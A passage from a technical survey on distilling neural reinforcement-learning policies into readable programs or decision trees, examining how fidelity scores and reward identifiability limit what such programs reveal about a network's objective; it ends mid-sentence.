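Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, give a condition for a gap in information. They study neural students that see less than their teachers, but the condition applies equally to programs. Let o(s) be what the student observes in state s. Imitation must fail somewhere if there are two states, s and s′, with

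$$o(s) = o(s') \quad\text{but}\quad \pi_T(s) \neq \pi_T(s')$$

The student has to treat the two states alike, but the teacher treats them differently. If such pairs occur with nonzero probability, no amount of data or search can bring the imitation loss to zero.

Suppose the teacher on the small board follows the coin rule, but the language offers only the counter's `column` and `row`. The coin is in the top-right corner in 70% of games, where the teacher first moves right, and in the top-left corner in the other 30%, where it first moves up. The best available program always moves right first, so it gets the first move wrong in 30% of games. If the coin is always in the top-right corner, the corner rule copies the teacher perfectly. A perfect match on familiar states is therefore no evidence that the language can express the teacher's objective.

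### Moving the teacher towards the program

One response to the gap is to change the teacher. PROPEL, which Verma, Le and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, introduced, never relies on a finished network to imitate. Its teacher is a mixture

$$h(s) = \pi(s) + \lambda f(s)$$

where π is the current program, f is a neural network that adds a correction to the program's output, and λ is a small number that limits the correction. The method alternates between two steps:

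1. Hold the program fixed and train f by reinforcement learning, so that the mixture performs better than the program alone.
2. Search for a new program that imitates the mixture, using DAgger to collect the states, and put it in place of the old one.

Because the mixture stays near a program, less is lost by imitating it than by imitating an unconstrained network. Verma and colleagues also prove that, if the cost function is convex in the policy, errors in the imitation step do not accumulate from round to round.

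PROPEL was tested on five TORCS tracks, with 25 random seeds for each. On G-Track, the median lap took 93.67 seconds with PROPEL's programs and 108.25 seconds with programs from Neurally Directed Program Search, which imitates a fixed network. The network's median was 78.82 seconds. On Alpine-2, the hardest track, the network and the programs that imitated it each crashed in 92% of runs, while PROPEL's programs crashed in 16%.

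These are good results for anyone who wants a program to drive the car, but they offer little to someone who wants to know what an existing network is pursuing, because PROPEL trains its teacher around the program. The main experiments started from a simple hand-written controller. When Verma and colleagues started from trained networks instead, the resulting agents failed on several tracks.

PROPEL's accelerator program has the same form as the 2018 program and reads the same two sensors. It switches between engine-speed targets of 0.45 and 0.39, while the earlier program switched between 0.44 and 0.40. Two quite different teachers led to nearly the same program. The shared language probably accounts for much of the resemblance, since it offers little besides switching between controllers, though the programs may also be alike because this is a good way to drive.

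RAIL similarly changes the information the teacher can use. It trains one encoder for the teacher's observations and another for the student's, so that both produce nearly the same representation of the same state, and the teacher learns to act from that representation alone. Mammadov and colleagues had to stop the reward signal from adjusting the encoders, because otherwise training put information that only the teacher had back into the representation. This suggests that a network trained on reward will tend to use whatever information helps it, including information its student lacks. RAIL removes such dependences, whereas an explanation of an existing network would have to include them.

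### Comparing one thing with another

A program can also have all the information it needs but lack an operator to combine it. In Pong, a sensible rule is to move the paddle up when it is below the ball. An ordinary decision tree tests one feature at a time, so it can check whether the paddle is above height 5 or the ball is above height 7, but it can't compare the two heights directly. If the paddle and ball can each be at ten heights, such a tree needs at least 19 leaves to get every comparison right. A tree that can test the difference between the two heights needs only two.

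Tests that combine features are called *oblique* because their boundaries are slanted relative to the axes. INTERPRETER's oblique tests subtract one feature from another and compare the result with a threshold. When Kohler and colleagues restricted the method to single-feature tests on Atari games, no tree came close to its teacher's score, even with many nodes. The boundaries of their Pong network were partly slanted, which explains the gap. In Tennis, even oblique trees of up to 64 nodes failed to match the teacher.

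*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) tests the same point more cleanly. In its agents, called SCoBots, a detector turns the screen into a list of objects with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed formulas then compute relations, including the distance between two objects and an object's speed. A small network learns to choose actions from these quantities, and VIPER distils it into a tree.

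The researchers then removed the relations but kept the objects. The trees got worse on six of nine Atari games, while the neural versions got noticeably worse on only one, Seaquest. Both kinds of agent still had the coordinates, and Delfosse and colleagues explain that a network can recompute the relations from them but a tree cannot. A network can therefore pursue a relational objective, such as staying level with the ball, even when that relation isn't one of its inputs. Whoever designs the language has to guess which relations the network computes. A wrong guess may produce a program that plays badly, which is easy to notice, or one that plays well by testing something correlated with the missing relation.

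Adding operators creates a different problem because it lets a program fit the data with meaningless comparisons. Kohler and colleagues argue that their two-feature tests stay readable because they represent things like distance along one axis. That is true when a test compares the positions of the paddle and the ball. But their Seaquest program also compares a shark's height with a submarine's previous horizontal position, and it is hard to see how a player could use that comparison.

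Kohler and colleagues also applied INTERPRETER to a teacher whose rule they knew. The teacher was a human expert's policy for fertilising maize in a crop simulator, which applies set amounts 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The extracted program matched the expert's actions 100% of the time, but it contains no test on the date alone. Its first line checks whether a nitrogen reading minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5. If the nitrogen reading took an unusual course, the program might fertilise on different days from the expert. Kohler and colleagues count the program as an explanation of the expert's heuristic, and an agronomist approved the features it relies on. But it does not correctly describe what the expert was tracking, and a language restricted to dates would have ruled out this error.

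### Features that never vary

Oblique tests need a lot of computing resources because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of features. In Seaquest, Kohler and colleagues began with 172 features, which form 14,706 pairs. Their tree-fitting ran out of memory on games of this size.

They solved this by masking *idle* features, which stay constant. In Pong the paddles only move up and down, so their horizontal positions never change. In Kangaroo the ladders don't move. Masking left 54 features in Seaquest and 1,431 pairs, about a tenth of the original number of pairs. In Tennis, where all 16 features vary, it removed nothing. Masking raised scores considerably in the ablation, although part of the gain comes from counting every run that ran out of memory as random play.

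Masking constant features doesn't limit what a tree can express on the states used for extraction. A test on a constant feature sends every state down the same branch, so no tree would include it. A test that compares a varying feature with a constant one can be replaced by a test on the varying feature alone. For example, if a ladder always stands at position 50, "player minus ladder is less than 3" and "player is less than 53" are true in the same states.

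The two tests come apart when the ladder moves, since only the first one follows it. Masking guarantees that the program contains the second. On the small board with the coin always in the top-right corner, `coin_column` and `coin_row` both stay at 3. An extractor that masks them has to write 3 in their place, and this is what happens to the coin rule:

```
before masking:  if column < coin_column: right
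                 elif column > coin_column: left
                 elif row < coin_row: up
                 else: down

after masking:   if column < 3: right
                 else: up
```

The branches for moving left and down also disappear, because no state on this board leads to them, and only the corner rule remains. Extraction has turned a network that seeks the coin wherever it is into a program that ignores coins, even though the two match on every state used in the extraction. This is the reverse of the CoinRun failure. A reader who trusted the program would diagnose goal misgeneralization in a network that had learned the right goal.

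Keeping the constant features would not fix this by itself. Programs with and without the coin fit the data equally well, so the tree-fitting procedure would not favor the one that mentions it. To recover the dependence, someone has to vary the feature and record how the teacher acts. Masking helps with this because it produces a list of the features that never changed during extraction, which the network may depend on but the program cannot.

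### Objects with names

The features in these Atari experiments were chosen to be readable. An Atari network normally receives the screen as pixels, but a test on one pixel would mean little to a reader. Delfosse et al. and Kohler et al. therefore use OCAtari, which reads the objects on the screen from the game's memory and lists their coordinates. The programs can then refer to values such as `Ball.y` or `Shark_0.x`.

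A program cannot refer to anything that is not in the list. Kohler and colleagues give the example of the oxygen bar in Seaquest, which shows when the player needs to surface. If the list omits it, no agent that works from the list can learn to act on it. In Ms. Pac-Man, object detectors may treat the maze walls as background, although a player has to navigate by them. Such omissions differ from poor detection. Delfosse and colleagues trained neural agents with a 5% chance of missing each object and random errors in the positions, and the agents learned comparable policies on every game except Kangaroo.

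How an omission affects an explanation depends on the teacher's inputs. The SCoBots teacher and its tree use the same object list, so neither can use a cue that the list omits. The tree may therefore describe its teacher accurately, but that teacher is a different agent from a network that plays from pixels. Without human guidance, agents that used object lists averaged 5,080 points on Asterix and 2,777 on Kangaroo, while pixel networks with the same training budget averaged 2,127 and 790. Policies with such different scores cannot be behaving alike, and there is little reason to assume they share a behavioural objective.

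If the teacher sees pixels and only the program is limited to a list of named objects, the program may substitute a listed object for an unlisted cue that the teacher uses. Suppose a CoinRun agent seeks the wall at the end of the level, and the list includes the player, the coin and the monsters but no walls. The coin is next to the wall in every ordinary level, so its position is an excellent substitute for the wall's. The extractor would probably write "if the coin is to the right, move right". The program would then have the intended goal of reaching the coin, even though the network seeks the wall, because the designers left walls off the list.

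### From a soft mixture to one program

Some methods avoid a separate teacher by training a blurred version of the program itself. Qiu and Zhu's π-PRL assigns a probability to every way of expanding the grammar up to some depth, and the policy's output is a weighted blend of all the resulting programs. Conditions are soft as well. Instead of choosing one branch, "if B then C else E" computes

$$\sigma(B)\cdot C + (1-\sigma(B))\cdot E$$

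where σ squeezes the value of the condition into a number between 0 and 1. Everything is now smooth, so ordinary reinforcement learning can adjust the structure and the numbers together. At the end, π-PRL keeps the most likely structure, discards the rest and trains the survivor further.

The blend stands in the place of a teacher here, and the discarding can do damage. Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026), in *DiPRL*, calculate how much. They write the blended policy as a sum over program paths ζ, the possible sequences of grammar choices:

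$$\pi(a \mid s) = \sum_{\zeta} P(\zeta)\,\pi_\zeta(a \mid s)$$

The *deleted mass* m is the total probability of the paths that do not survive. If J is the expected return and π̃ the surviving program, then

$$J(\tilde\pi) - J(\pi) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[m\,\big(Q_{\text{keep}}(s) - Q_{\text{del}}(s)\big)\Big]$$

Here Q_del is the average value of the deleted paths, Q_keep is the average value of the paths that receive their probability, and the expectation is over the states the surviving program visits. If the two values never differ by more than Δ, the return changes by at most Δm/(1 − γ). Suppose three paths have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Keeping only the first gives m = 0.4, so with γ = 0.99 and Δ = 1 the return could fall by up to 40. If the probabilities were 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, it could fall by at most 2.

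DiPRL makes the blend nearly discrete before discarding any paths. It does this by penalising the entropy H of the path probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread. The deleted probability mass cannot exceed 1 − e^(−H), which is at most H, so low entropy guarantees that little is lost. During training, DiPRL automatically strengthens the penalty while the entropy is above a small target and weakens it once the entropy is below. This matters because a weak penalty leaves useful behaviour spread over several paths, while a strong one commits the search to a poor structure too early. On DoorKey, a task of fetching a key and opening a door, the score fell from 0.62 to 0.13 during extraction with one weak fixed penalty, but stayed at 0.95 with the automatic penalty.

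| Task | π-PRL, blend | π-PRL, one program | π-PRL, after more training | DiPRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.95 |
| HalfCheetah Hurdle | 250 | −849 | −444 | 724 |
| Ant CrossMaze | 363 | −506 | −224 | 220 |

These are average rewards over only three runs, and some vary widely. On the last task, where a four-legged robot moves through a maze, the blend still outperformed DiPRL's program, so part of what the blend had learned may not fit into a single program of this form. The language has conditions but no loops or memory, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that DiPRL may therefore settle on a readable but inferior policy.

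The HalfCheetah result also shows a limit of the bound. π-PRL's normalised entropy on that task had already fallen to 0.004 before extraction, so almost no mass remained to delete, yet the reward collapsed. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the hard thresholds that replace the soft conditions. When B equals 0.1, the soft version mixes the two branches at about 52% and 48%, while the hard version runs only the first, and the deleted mass does not include this change.

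The bound also doesn't limit changes in behaviour that leave the return unchanged. Suppose a blend on the small board gives 60% to "right, then up" and 40% to "up, then right". Both routes reach the top-right coin in four moves, so deleting the second doesn't reduce the return. The blend was weighted only slightly towards going right first, but the remaining program always does so, and a reader might look for a reason.

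Researchers who work on trees have reached a similar conclusion. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) attributes the loss to a mismatch between the policy that training optimises and the one that people read. Its method, SYMPOL, trains the readable tree directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) compares scores before and after conversion and finds large drops on several control tasks, both for trees distilled from networks and for soft trees converted to hard ones. The comparison uses reward, so it would miss a change of objective that left the reward intact. Direct training ensures that the tree people read is the policy that acts, but it does so by replacing the network, so it doesn't explain a network already in use.

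## How fidelity is measured, and what a high score can hide

Researchers check an extracted program against its teacher with a fidelity score, but they compute the score in several ways. An early definition comes from a 1995 survey of methods for extracting rules from neural networks. As Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning*, recount it, fidelity is the probability

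$$P\big(\hat c(X) = nn(X)\big)$$

that the extracted rules ĉ and the network nn give the same answer to an input X. The survey listed accuracy, the probability of giving the right answer, as a separate criterion. Rules that reproduce a network's mistakes have high fidelity and low accuracy. The definition leaves open which inputs X stands for. For a policy the inputs are states, and the choice of states can change the score a great deal.

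"Fidelity" also has an unrelated use in testing explanations that mark some features or moments as critical. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes tests in which researchers remove the marked items and measure how far the agent's performance falls. Such a test can show that an agent depends on a feature, but not that a program copies the agent, so the two kinds of fidelity score aren't comparable.

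### Action agreement

For policies with a fixed menu of actions, the usual measure is action agreement, the share of tested states S on which the program π̂ and the teacher π_T choose the same action:

$$F = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}\{\hat\pi(s) = \pi_T(s)\}$$

Agreement can detect any difference in the chosen action, even one that does not reduce reward, as long as it occurs in a state in S. It counts all disagreements equally, unlike VIPER's value-weighted loss.

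A small example shows how much the fidelity score depends on S. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor 11 cells long and moves one cell left or right per turn. An episode ends when the agent reaches a coin worth one point. The coin is at the right end in 995 of 1,000 episodes and at the left end in the other 5. The teacher seeks the coin, and the extracted program always moves right.

The teacher needs five moves per episode, so it acts in 5,000 states. The program chooses the same move in 4,975 of them, or 99.5%. It chooses a different move in all 25 of the remaining states, where the coin is on the left and the two goals therefore require different moves.

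The same two policies get quite different scores on other sets of states:

| Source of the tested states | States | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's episodes | 5,000 | 99.5% |
| Program's episodes, limit of 100 moves | 5,475 | 90.9% |
| Program's episodes, limit of 1,000 moves | 9,975 | 49.9% |
| Every possible state, once each | 20 | 50% |

When the coin is on the left, the program walks to the right-hand wall and pushes against it until time runs out. Each push counts as another disagreement with the neural policy, so a longer time limit lowers the score. A fidelity score therefore means little unless the researchers say whose episodes the states came from.

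Suppose the teacher is the one that always moves right, and an extractor has to choose between a program that does the same and a program that seeks the coin. The faithful program collects 995 coins, and the coin-seeking program collects all 1,000. An extractor that keeps the program with the higher return will choose the coin-seeking one, and its readers will conclude that the network seeks coins. The faithful program would score higher on agreement, but only if the test includes some of the five episodes with the coin on the left, because both programs score 100% on the other 995.

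In general, let ε be the probability, under the test distribution, of a state in which two goals call for different actions. If the teacher pursues one goal flawlessly and the program pursues the other flawlessly, they agree with probability 1 − ε, so agreement can be this high whichever goal the program copied.

A program that seeks the coin but picks the wrong move in 1% of states would agree with the coin-seeking teacher in 99% of them. The program that ignores the coin agrees in 99.5%, so an extractor that chose by agreement would keep the program with the wrong goal. This can happen whenever the program with the right goal makes mistakes in more states than those where the two goals call for different moves.

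### What a clean sample shows

Suppose an evaluator tests n states and finds no disagreement at all. If the true disagreement rate is ε and the states are independent draws from the test distribution, the probability of this result is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n$$

If an evaluator samples n states and finds no disagreement, they can be 95% confident that the true disagreement rate is below about 3/n. For 20,000 states, that is 0.015%.

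However, states from the same episode are not independent. In the corridor, the 25 states that separate the goals all come from five episodes. A sample of 1,000 states drawn independently has a 0.7% chance of missing them all. A sample of 1,000 states from 200 complete episodes has a 37% chance, because each episode contributes either five such states or none. It is therefore safer to use the number of episodes as n, or the number of levels if many episodes share a level.

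Even a sound bound applies only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. If the coin starts to appear on the left in half of the episodes, the states that separate the goals become 100 times as common, and the disagreement rate on the teacher's states rises from 0.5% to 50%. If a new environment makes no state more than w times as likely as before, the disagreement rate can grow at most w-fold. But no finite w exists when the new environment includes states that never occurred under the test distribution, such as those in CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin, so the sample gives no bound.

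Small disagreement rates can also add up within an episode. In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) trained teams of simulated drones to exchange messages and capture three targets on a 20-by-20 grid, then distilled each drone's network into a decision tree. With teams of five, the trees matched the networks on 97.9% of 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. This took about 1,800 internal nodes per tree and 50 features designed for the task. When the trees used the drones' raw observations instead, agreement was only 78.2%.

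Farooq and Iqbal wanted to carry safety results over from the trees to the networks. If p̂ is the probability of some bad event under the tree, the probability p under the network satisfies

$$p \le \hat p + T\varepsilon$$

where T is the number of steps in an episode and ε is the disagreement rate. Tε is the average number of disagreements per episode. With 200 steps and a rate of 2.1% it comes to 4.2, and since no probability exceeds 1, the bound says nothing. A 98% match still allows several departures from the teacher in every episode.

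They therefore ran the networks themselves for 10,000 episodes and compared the results with those of a probabilistic model built from the trees. The model gave a collision probability of 0.3%, close to the networks' 0.2%. It was further off on the task the drones were trained for, giving a 43.8% probability of capturing all three targets, compared with 48.2% for the networks. The trees were least faithful where the drones had the most teammates to coordinate with. Some 68% of the disagreements came in crowded regions, where a drone had at least three others in communication range, and only 7% came when another drone was within two cells. All these figures assume random starting positions, and Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered or adversarial starts could give different results.

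### Squared error for continuous actions

When an action is a number, such as a force or a steering angle, exact agreement almost never happens. *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction* (2017) already used accuracy for discrete actions and mean squared error for continuous ones:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\big(\hat\pi(s) - \pi_T(s)\big)^2$$

Unlike agreement, mean squared error (MSE) measures how far apart two actions are. But because it is an average, different patterns of error can produce the same score. An error of 0.1 in every state gives an MSE of 0.01, and so does an error of 1 in one state out of 100. The first program is slightly inaccurate everywhere, while the second could pursue a different goal in that one rare state and match the policy exactly in the other 99. Reporting the largest error alongside the average would distinguish them.

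The raw number also depends on the units of the action, so Lopez-Miguel and colleagues scaled it by the output range to compare results across their nine control tasks. They trained three teachers per task and extracted three programs from each. ORCAID's rules and those of Cubist, an existing rule learner, came closest to the teachers. Ordinary decision trees and RuleFit usually had larger errors, and on some tasks their return was less than 75% of the teacher's.

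### Return ratio

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues measure performance separately from fidelity, by the ratio of the program's average return to the teacher's:

$$\frac{G_{\hat\pi}}{G_{\pi_T}}$$

A perfect copy has a ratio of 1. The ratio can reveal mistakes that ruin an episode, however rare they are among the tested states, but not differences in behaviour that leave the return unchanged. A ratio well above 1 is also evidence against a close copy, though authors tend to present it as a success.

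Recent results show that return and agreement are only loosely connected. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) extracted simple models from agents that played the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. SILVER uses Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the input features, to find states on the boundary between one action and another. Qian and Zhao labelled these states with the teacher's actions and fitted the models to them, using only 36 boundary points for Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for RoadRunner.

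The agreement rates here are averages over 100 episodes. In Ms. Pac-Man, a logistic regression agreed with its teacher 82.9% of the time but played badly. In RoadRunner, a decision tree agreed with its teacher only 54.7% of the time but scored slightly higher than the teacher.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) drops the boundary points and fits the models to every state the teacher visited in its recorded episodes. It also adds LunarLander, in which the agent must land a spacecraft gently between two flags. The table gives each model's return as a percentage of its teacher's, for teachers trained with three standard algorithms.

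| LunarLander teacher | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1471.0% |

A negative percentage means the model's return had the opposite sign from the teacher's. The linear models made small errors at each step until the lander crashed. For the DQN teacher, the tree agreed with the network on 78.0% of states and the logistic regression on 73.0%, but the logistic regression earned more than four times the tree's return and about twice the teacher's.

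Qian and colleagues respond by treating return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary check. But neither model reliably shows what the DQN teacher was pursuing, because each differs from the teacher in more than a fifth of the states. The logistic regression's higher return shows only that its actions in those states were better.

Perfect agreement can also be uninformative. On both Atari games in *ReShap*, the A2C teacher took the same action in every recorded state (173,506 in Ms. Pac-Man and 278,159 in RoadRunner). Each extracted tree has one leaf and matches the teacher completely, which Qian and colleagues rightly say carries no information.

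A less extreme version of the problem is probably common. If a teacher takes one action 95% of the time, a program that always takes that action scores 95%. Papers could report that program's score as a baseline, or test on equal numbers of states for each of the teacher's actions, which is how Dahlin and colleagues balanced their training data. In the corridor, a balanced test would cut the score of "always move right" from 99.5% to 50%, but only because the rare goal happens to call for a rare action.

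### Distance between value functions

An average return can conceal gains and losses that cancel out. If a program wins from the starting positions where its teacher loses, and loses from an equal number where its teacher wins, the return ratio is 1. Dahlin and colleagues propose a measure that compares the two policies start by start. They let each policy play from the same m states, record the returns as estimates of the value functions V̂, and compute

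$$\text{NRMSE} = \frac{1}{\max_s |\hat V_{\hat\pi}(s)|}\sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{s}\big(\hat V_{\pi_T}(s) - \hat V_{\hat\pi}(s)\big)^2}$$

In the corridor with the coin-seeking teacher, this distance is 0.07 when the starting states are weighted by how often they occur, and 0.71 over all 20 possible states. The distance is more sensitive to rare failures than the return ratio, which differs from 1 by only 0.005.

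But this measure still compares rewards. When the coin is on the left, a policy that always moves right and a policy that never leaves the starting cell both earn nothing, so the distance between them in those episodes is zero despite their different behavior. Like value-based weights, the measure therefore fails in environments where a teacher with the wrong goal earns no reward.

Dahlin and colleagues tried it on MountainCar, where an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They extracted trees of depth 2 to 9. As the ordinary decision trees grew deeper, their agreement with the network rose steadily on a grid of 10,000 states, but the value distance, measured from 400 starting states, grew slightly instead of shrinking. Someone choosing by value distance might well have passed over the deepest tree, which had the highest agreement. Agreement was the better predictor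 of return on this task.

On cart-pole, a tree with only three tests and the 38,531-parameter network both achieved the maximum return. Neither fidelity measure tracked return consistently across the trees Dahlin and colleagues tried. They suggest that their grid contained many states that a competent controller rarely reaches. Such a grid predicts performance in ordinary play poorly, but it is better suited to finding differences between goals, which may appear only in states outside ordinary play.

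Fidelity scores also depend on the choice of held-out data. Dahlin and colleagues studied a car-racing game with images as input, and took the training and test frames for each track from the same ten episodes, all of which began at the same point. Deep trees agreed with the network almost perfectly on the test frames. This is good evidence that the trees could copy the network on that track, but the test frames were so similar to the training frames that the score provides hardly any evidence about other situations.

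### A smooth controller and a jerky copy

A perfect return ratio can leave out much of a policy's behaviour, as an experiment with a pole on a cart shows. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) trained a network that could apply any force between −3 and 3. The network earned one point for each step that the pole stayed within a set angle, up to a maximum of 1,000. It reached the maximum in every test episode, holding the pole almost vertical with small, smooth adjustments.

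They then extracted a decision tree of depth 7. To teach the tree to recover, they added random noise to the network's actions while collecting data, which pushed the pole close to falling. They also gave the tree an extra feature, the pole's angle plus a multiple of its angular velocity, so that one test could account for both the pole's position and its motion.

The tree balanced the pole for all 1,000 steps in all 50 episodes. The network also scored 1,000 every time, so the tree's return ratio was 1 and its value distance over those starts would be zero. Al-Tamari and Kadour report a strong correlation between the forces that the tree and the network chose in the same recorded states.

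When each ran on its own, however, they behaved quite differently. The tree can output only a limited set of forces, one for each leaf, and it switched rapidly between pushing one way and pushing the other. The pole rocked from side to side instead of standing still. Al-Tamari and Kadour point out that such switching could wear out real machinery. (They put the swing at about ±0.5 radians, which conflicts with their own failure limit of ±0.209, so its true size is unclear.)

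The reward could not reflect any of this, because the policy earns one point per step whether the pole is still or rocking. Bastani and colleagues also report perfect reward for a decision tree on cart-pole, but that result doesn't show how the tree keeps the pole balanced either. When many policies can reach a task's maximum score, equal return is weak evidence that two of them behave alike.

Whether the tree kept the network's objective depends on how precisely one describes that objective. Both policies keep the pole from falling, but only the network's behaviour fits the description "hold the pole upright and still". A reader of the tree might conclude that the network tolerates a swing and acts only when the pole crosses a threshold, but the thresholds came from the form of the tree.

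### Searching for the worst case

Averages give little weight to rare states, however revealing they are. An alternative is to let an adversary look for an input on which program and teacher differ. For numerical actions, the worst-case error is

$$\max_{s \in S}\,\big|\hat\pi(s) - \pi_T(s)\big|$$

and for discrete actions the question is whether any state in S produces a disagreement. A small tree will almost certainly disagree with its network somewhere, so a bare yes isn't very informative. The state that the search finds is more useful, because a person can check whether the program merely slipped there or was heading for something else.

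Hasan (2026), in *Bounded Behavioral Indistinguishability for Black-Box LLM Distillation*, develops a worst-case measure for language models, based on a game from cryptography:

1. A challenger secretly picks the teacher or the student, with equal probability.
2. The adversary sends up to q prompts, and the chosen model answers them.
3. The adversary guesses which model it was.

The adversary's advantage is the distance between its success rate and pure chance:

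$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[\text{correct guess}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

A student's score is the largest advantage any adversary in a stated class can achieve, given q prompts, a fixed computing budget and a stated prompt distribution. Lower is better, and the maximum is 0.5.

The same game works for policies. Suppose an adversary knows that it faces either the coin-seeking teacher or the program that always moves right. If it can only watch q random episodes, it must wait for one with the coin on the left, and its advantage is ½(1 − 0.995^q). That is 0.0025 for one episode and about 0.2 for 100. If it can place the coin, it puts the coin on the left and has the maximum advantage after a single move. Controlling the environment therefore helps the adversary far more than watching more episodes, at least when it knows what to vary.

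In practice, nobody can try every adversary. Hasan trained small models from the Qwen and Llama families on 4,000 responses from larger models in the same family, and tested them on 1,000 other prompts. For Qwen, a standard measure of similarity in meaning rose from 0.788 to 0.862. Yet a judge that saw both models' answers to the same prompt could still pick out the teacher's 58.1% of the time, down from 65.8% before distillation. (These rates count only the cases in which the judge made the same choice after the answers swapped places.)

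For Llama, Hasan trained two classifiers to tell teacher from student. One was right 49.9% of the time, no better than chance, and the other 54.5%. An evaluator who had tried only the first would have found no difference between the models.

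## Why matching actions does not settle the objective

Suppose an extracted program picks the same action as its teacher in every state of every environment, including CoinRun levels with a misplaced coin. The program then has the teacher's behavioural objective, because such an objective depends only on behaviour. For example, the calculation that Langosco and colleagues proposed for ranking candidate goals uses only trajectories and a prior over goals. Two policies that always act alike produce the same trajectories, so the calculation ranks the goals the same way for both.

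This is the strongest argument for distillation. It establishes that the program and the teacher share an objective, but not what that objective is. Someone still has to infer the objective from the actions, and many different rewards can explain the same complete set of actions.

### Many rewards for one policy

A reward is *partially identifiable* if several candidate rewards would fit even unlimited data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) work out how much ambiguity remains with different kinds of data in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They treat a data source as a function f that maps a reward to something observable, such as a policy. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), no data from that source can distinguish R₁ from R₂.

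The best-known ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which they credit to a 1999 paper by Ng and colleagues. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state s, with zero for states that end the episode. The reward for moving from s to s′ then changes to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Over an episode, the added terms cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Entering a state adds γΦ of that state, and leaving it one step later subtracts the same amount after discounting. Actions can't change −Φ(s₀), so the best policy stays the same.

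In this example, three squares, A, B and C, lie in a row. Collecting the coin on C earns 10 and ends the game, γ is 0.9, and moving left from A keeps the counter on A. Φ(A) is 20, and Φ(B) and Φ(C) are both 0. In the table, the value of a move is the return from making it and then playing optimally.

| Move | R | R′ | Value under R | Value under R′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, left (stays in A) | 0 | −2 | 8.1 | −11.9 |
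| A, right (to B) | 0 | −20 | 9 | −11 |
| B, left (to A) | 0 | 18 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| B, right (to C) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Under R′, stepping from B back to A earns more than the coin does, and leaving A carries a penalty of 20. Moving right is still the best choice in both squares, by the same margins as before, 0.9 in A and 1.9 in B. However, a reader who saw only these rewards would probably conclude that the agent's objective is to be in A.

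With a discount factor of 0.9, R and R′ rank all the routes from a given start in the same order, so they can fairly be described as the same goal written in two ways. If the discount factor drops to 0.5, an agent that maximises R still goes to the coin, but one that maximises R′ does better by moving from B to A and staying there, for a return of 16 instead of 10. The two agents then choose different actions in both squares.

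### How much the actions reveal

The size of the ambiguity depends on how the agent turns its reward into actions. For an agent that always acts optimally, it is larger than potential shaping alone. Skalse and colleagues show that a reward R₂ has the same optimal policies as R exactly when some function Ψ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\Psi(S')\big] \le \Psi(s)$$

for every state and action, with equality only for the actions that are optimal under R. Here S′ is the next state, and Ψ plays the part of a new value function. An observer can choose Ψ freely, and can also make a wrong move as costly as they like. The margin of 0.9 in square A could be 0.001 or 1,000, and the agent would still move right.

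A noisy agent's behavior reveals more about its reward. Suppose it chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β measures how closely the agent sticks to the best action. With β = 1, an agent that pursues R moves right 71% of the time in A and 87% of the time in B. If the coin were worth 20, these figures would be 86% and 98%. The probabilities depend on how much better one action is than another, so they rule out most of the rewards that fit an optimal agent. They can't distinguish rewards that differ only by potential shaping or by certain changes in how a move's reward is divided among its possible outcomes.

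Many neural teachers output probabilities, while an ordinary decision tree extracted from one outputs a single action. The tree can match the teacher's most likely action in every state and still discard the margins between action probabilities, which are evidence about the reward. These margins are good evidence only if the teacher's probabilities track its action values, and in a trained network they may do so only roughly.

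Because rewards can be divided among outcomes in different ways, a reward inferred from behaviour can be unreliable in a new environment. In the three-square game, no move leads straight from A to C, so the reward for that jump could be any number without affecting the policy. If a new version of the game allows the jump, the inferred reward gives no reliable guidance about it. Skalse and colleagues prove this more generally. If a state and action lead to different outcomes in the new environment than in the old one, then for any average value, some reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly assigns that value to them. They note that this result depends on letting the reward vary with the next state.

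All of this assumes unlimited data. They also note that the ambiguity is harmless for some purposes. Most kinds of data are good enough for computing an optimal policy for the environment that supplied them. The ambiguity becomes a problem when someone uses the inferred reward to predict behaviour in other environments, which is the main reason for wanting to know a network's objective.

### Observing the agent under different conditions

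Economists recognized this problem before machine-learning researchers did. A model fitted to people's past choices can fail when economic policy changes, because people change their choices in response. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, cite this as a reason to identify the specific reward an agent faces, and they ask which observations would determine it.

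Their agents maximise reward plus a bonus for varying their actions, with a coefficient λ that sets the size of the bonus. If π is the observed policy and T gives the probability of each next state, one can choose any function v and compute

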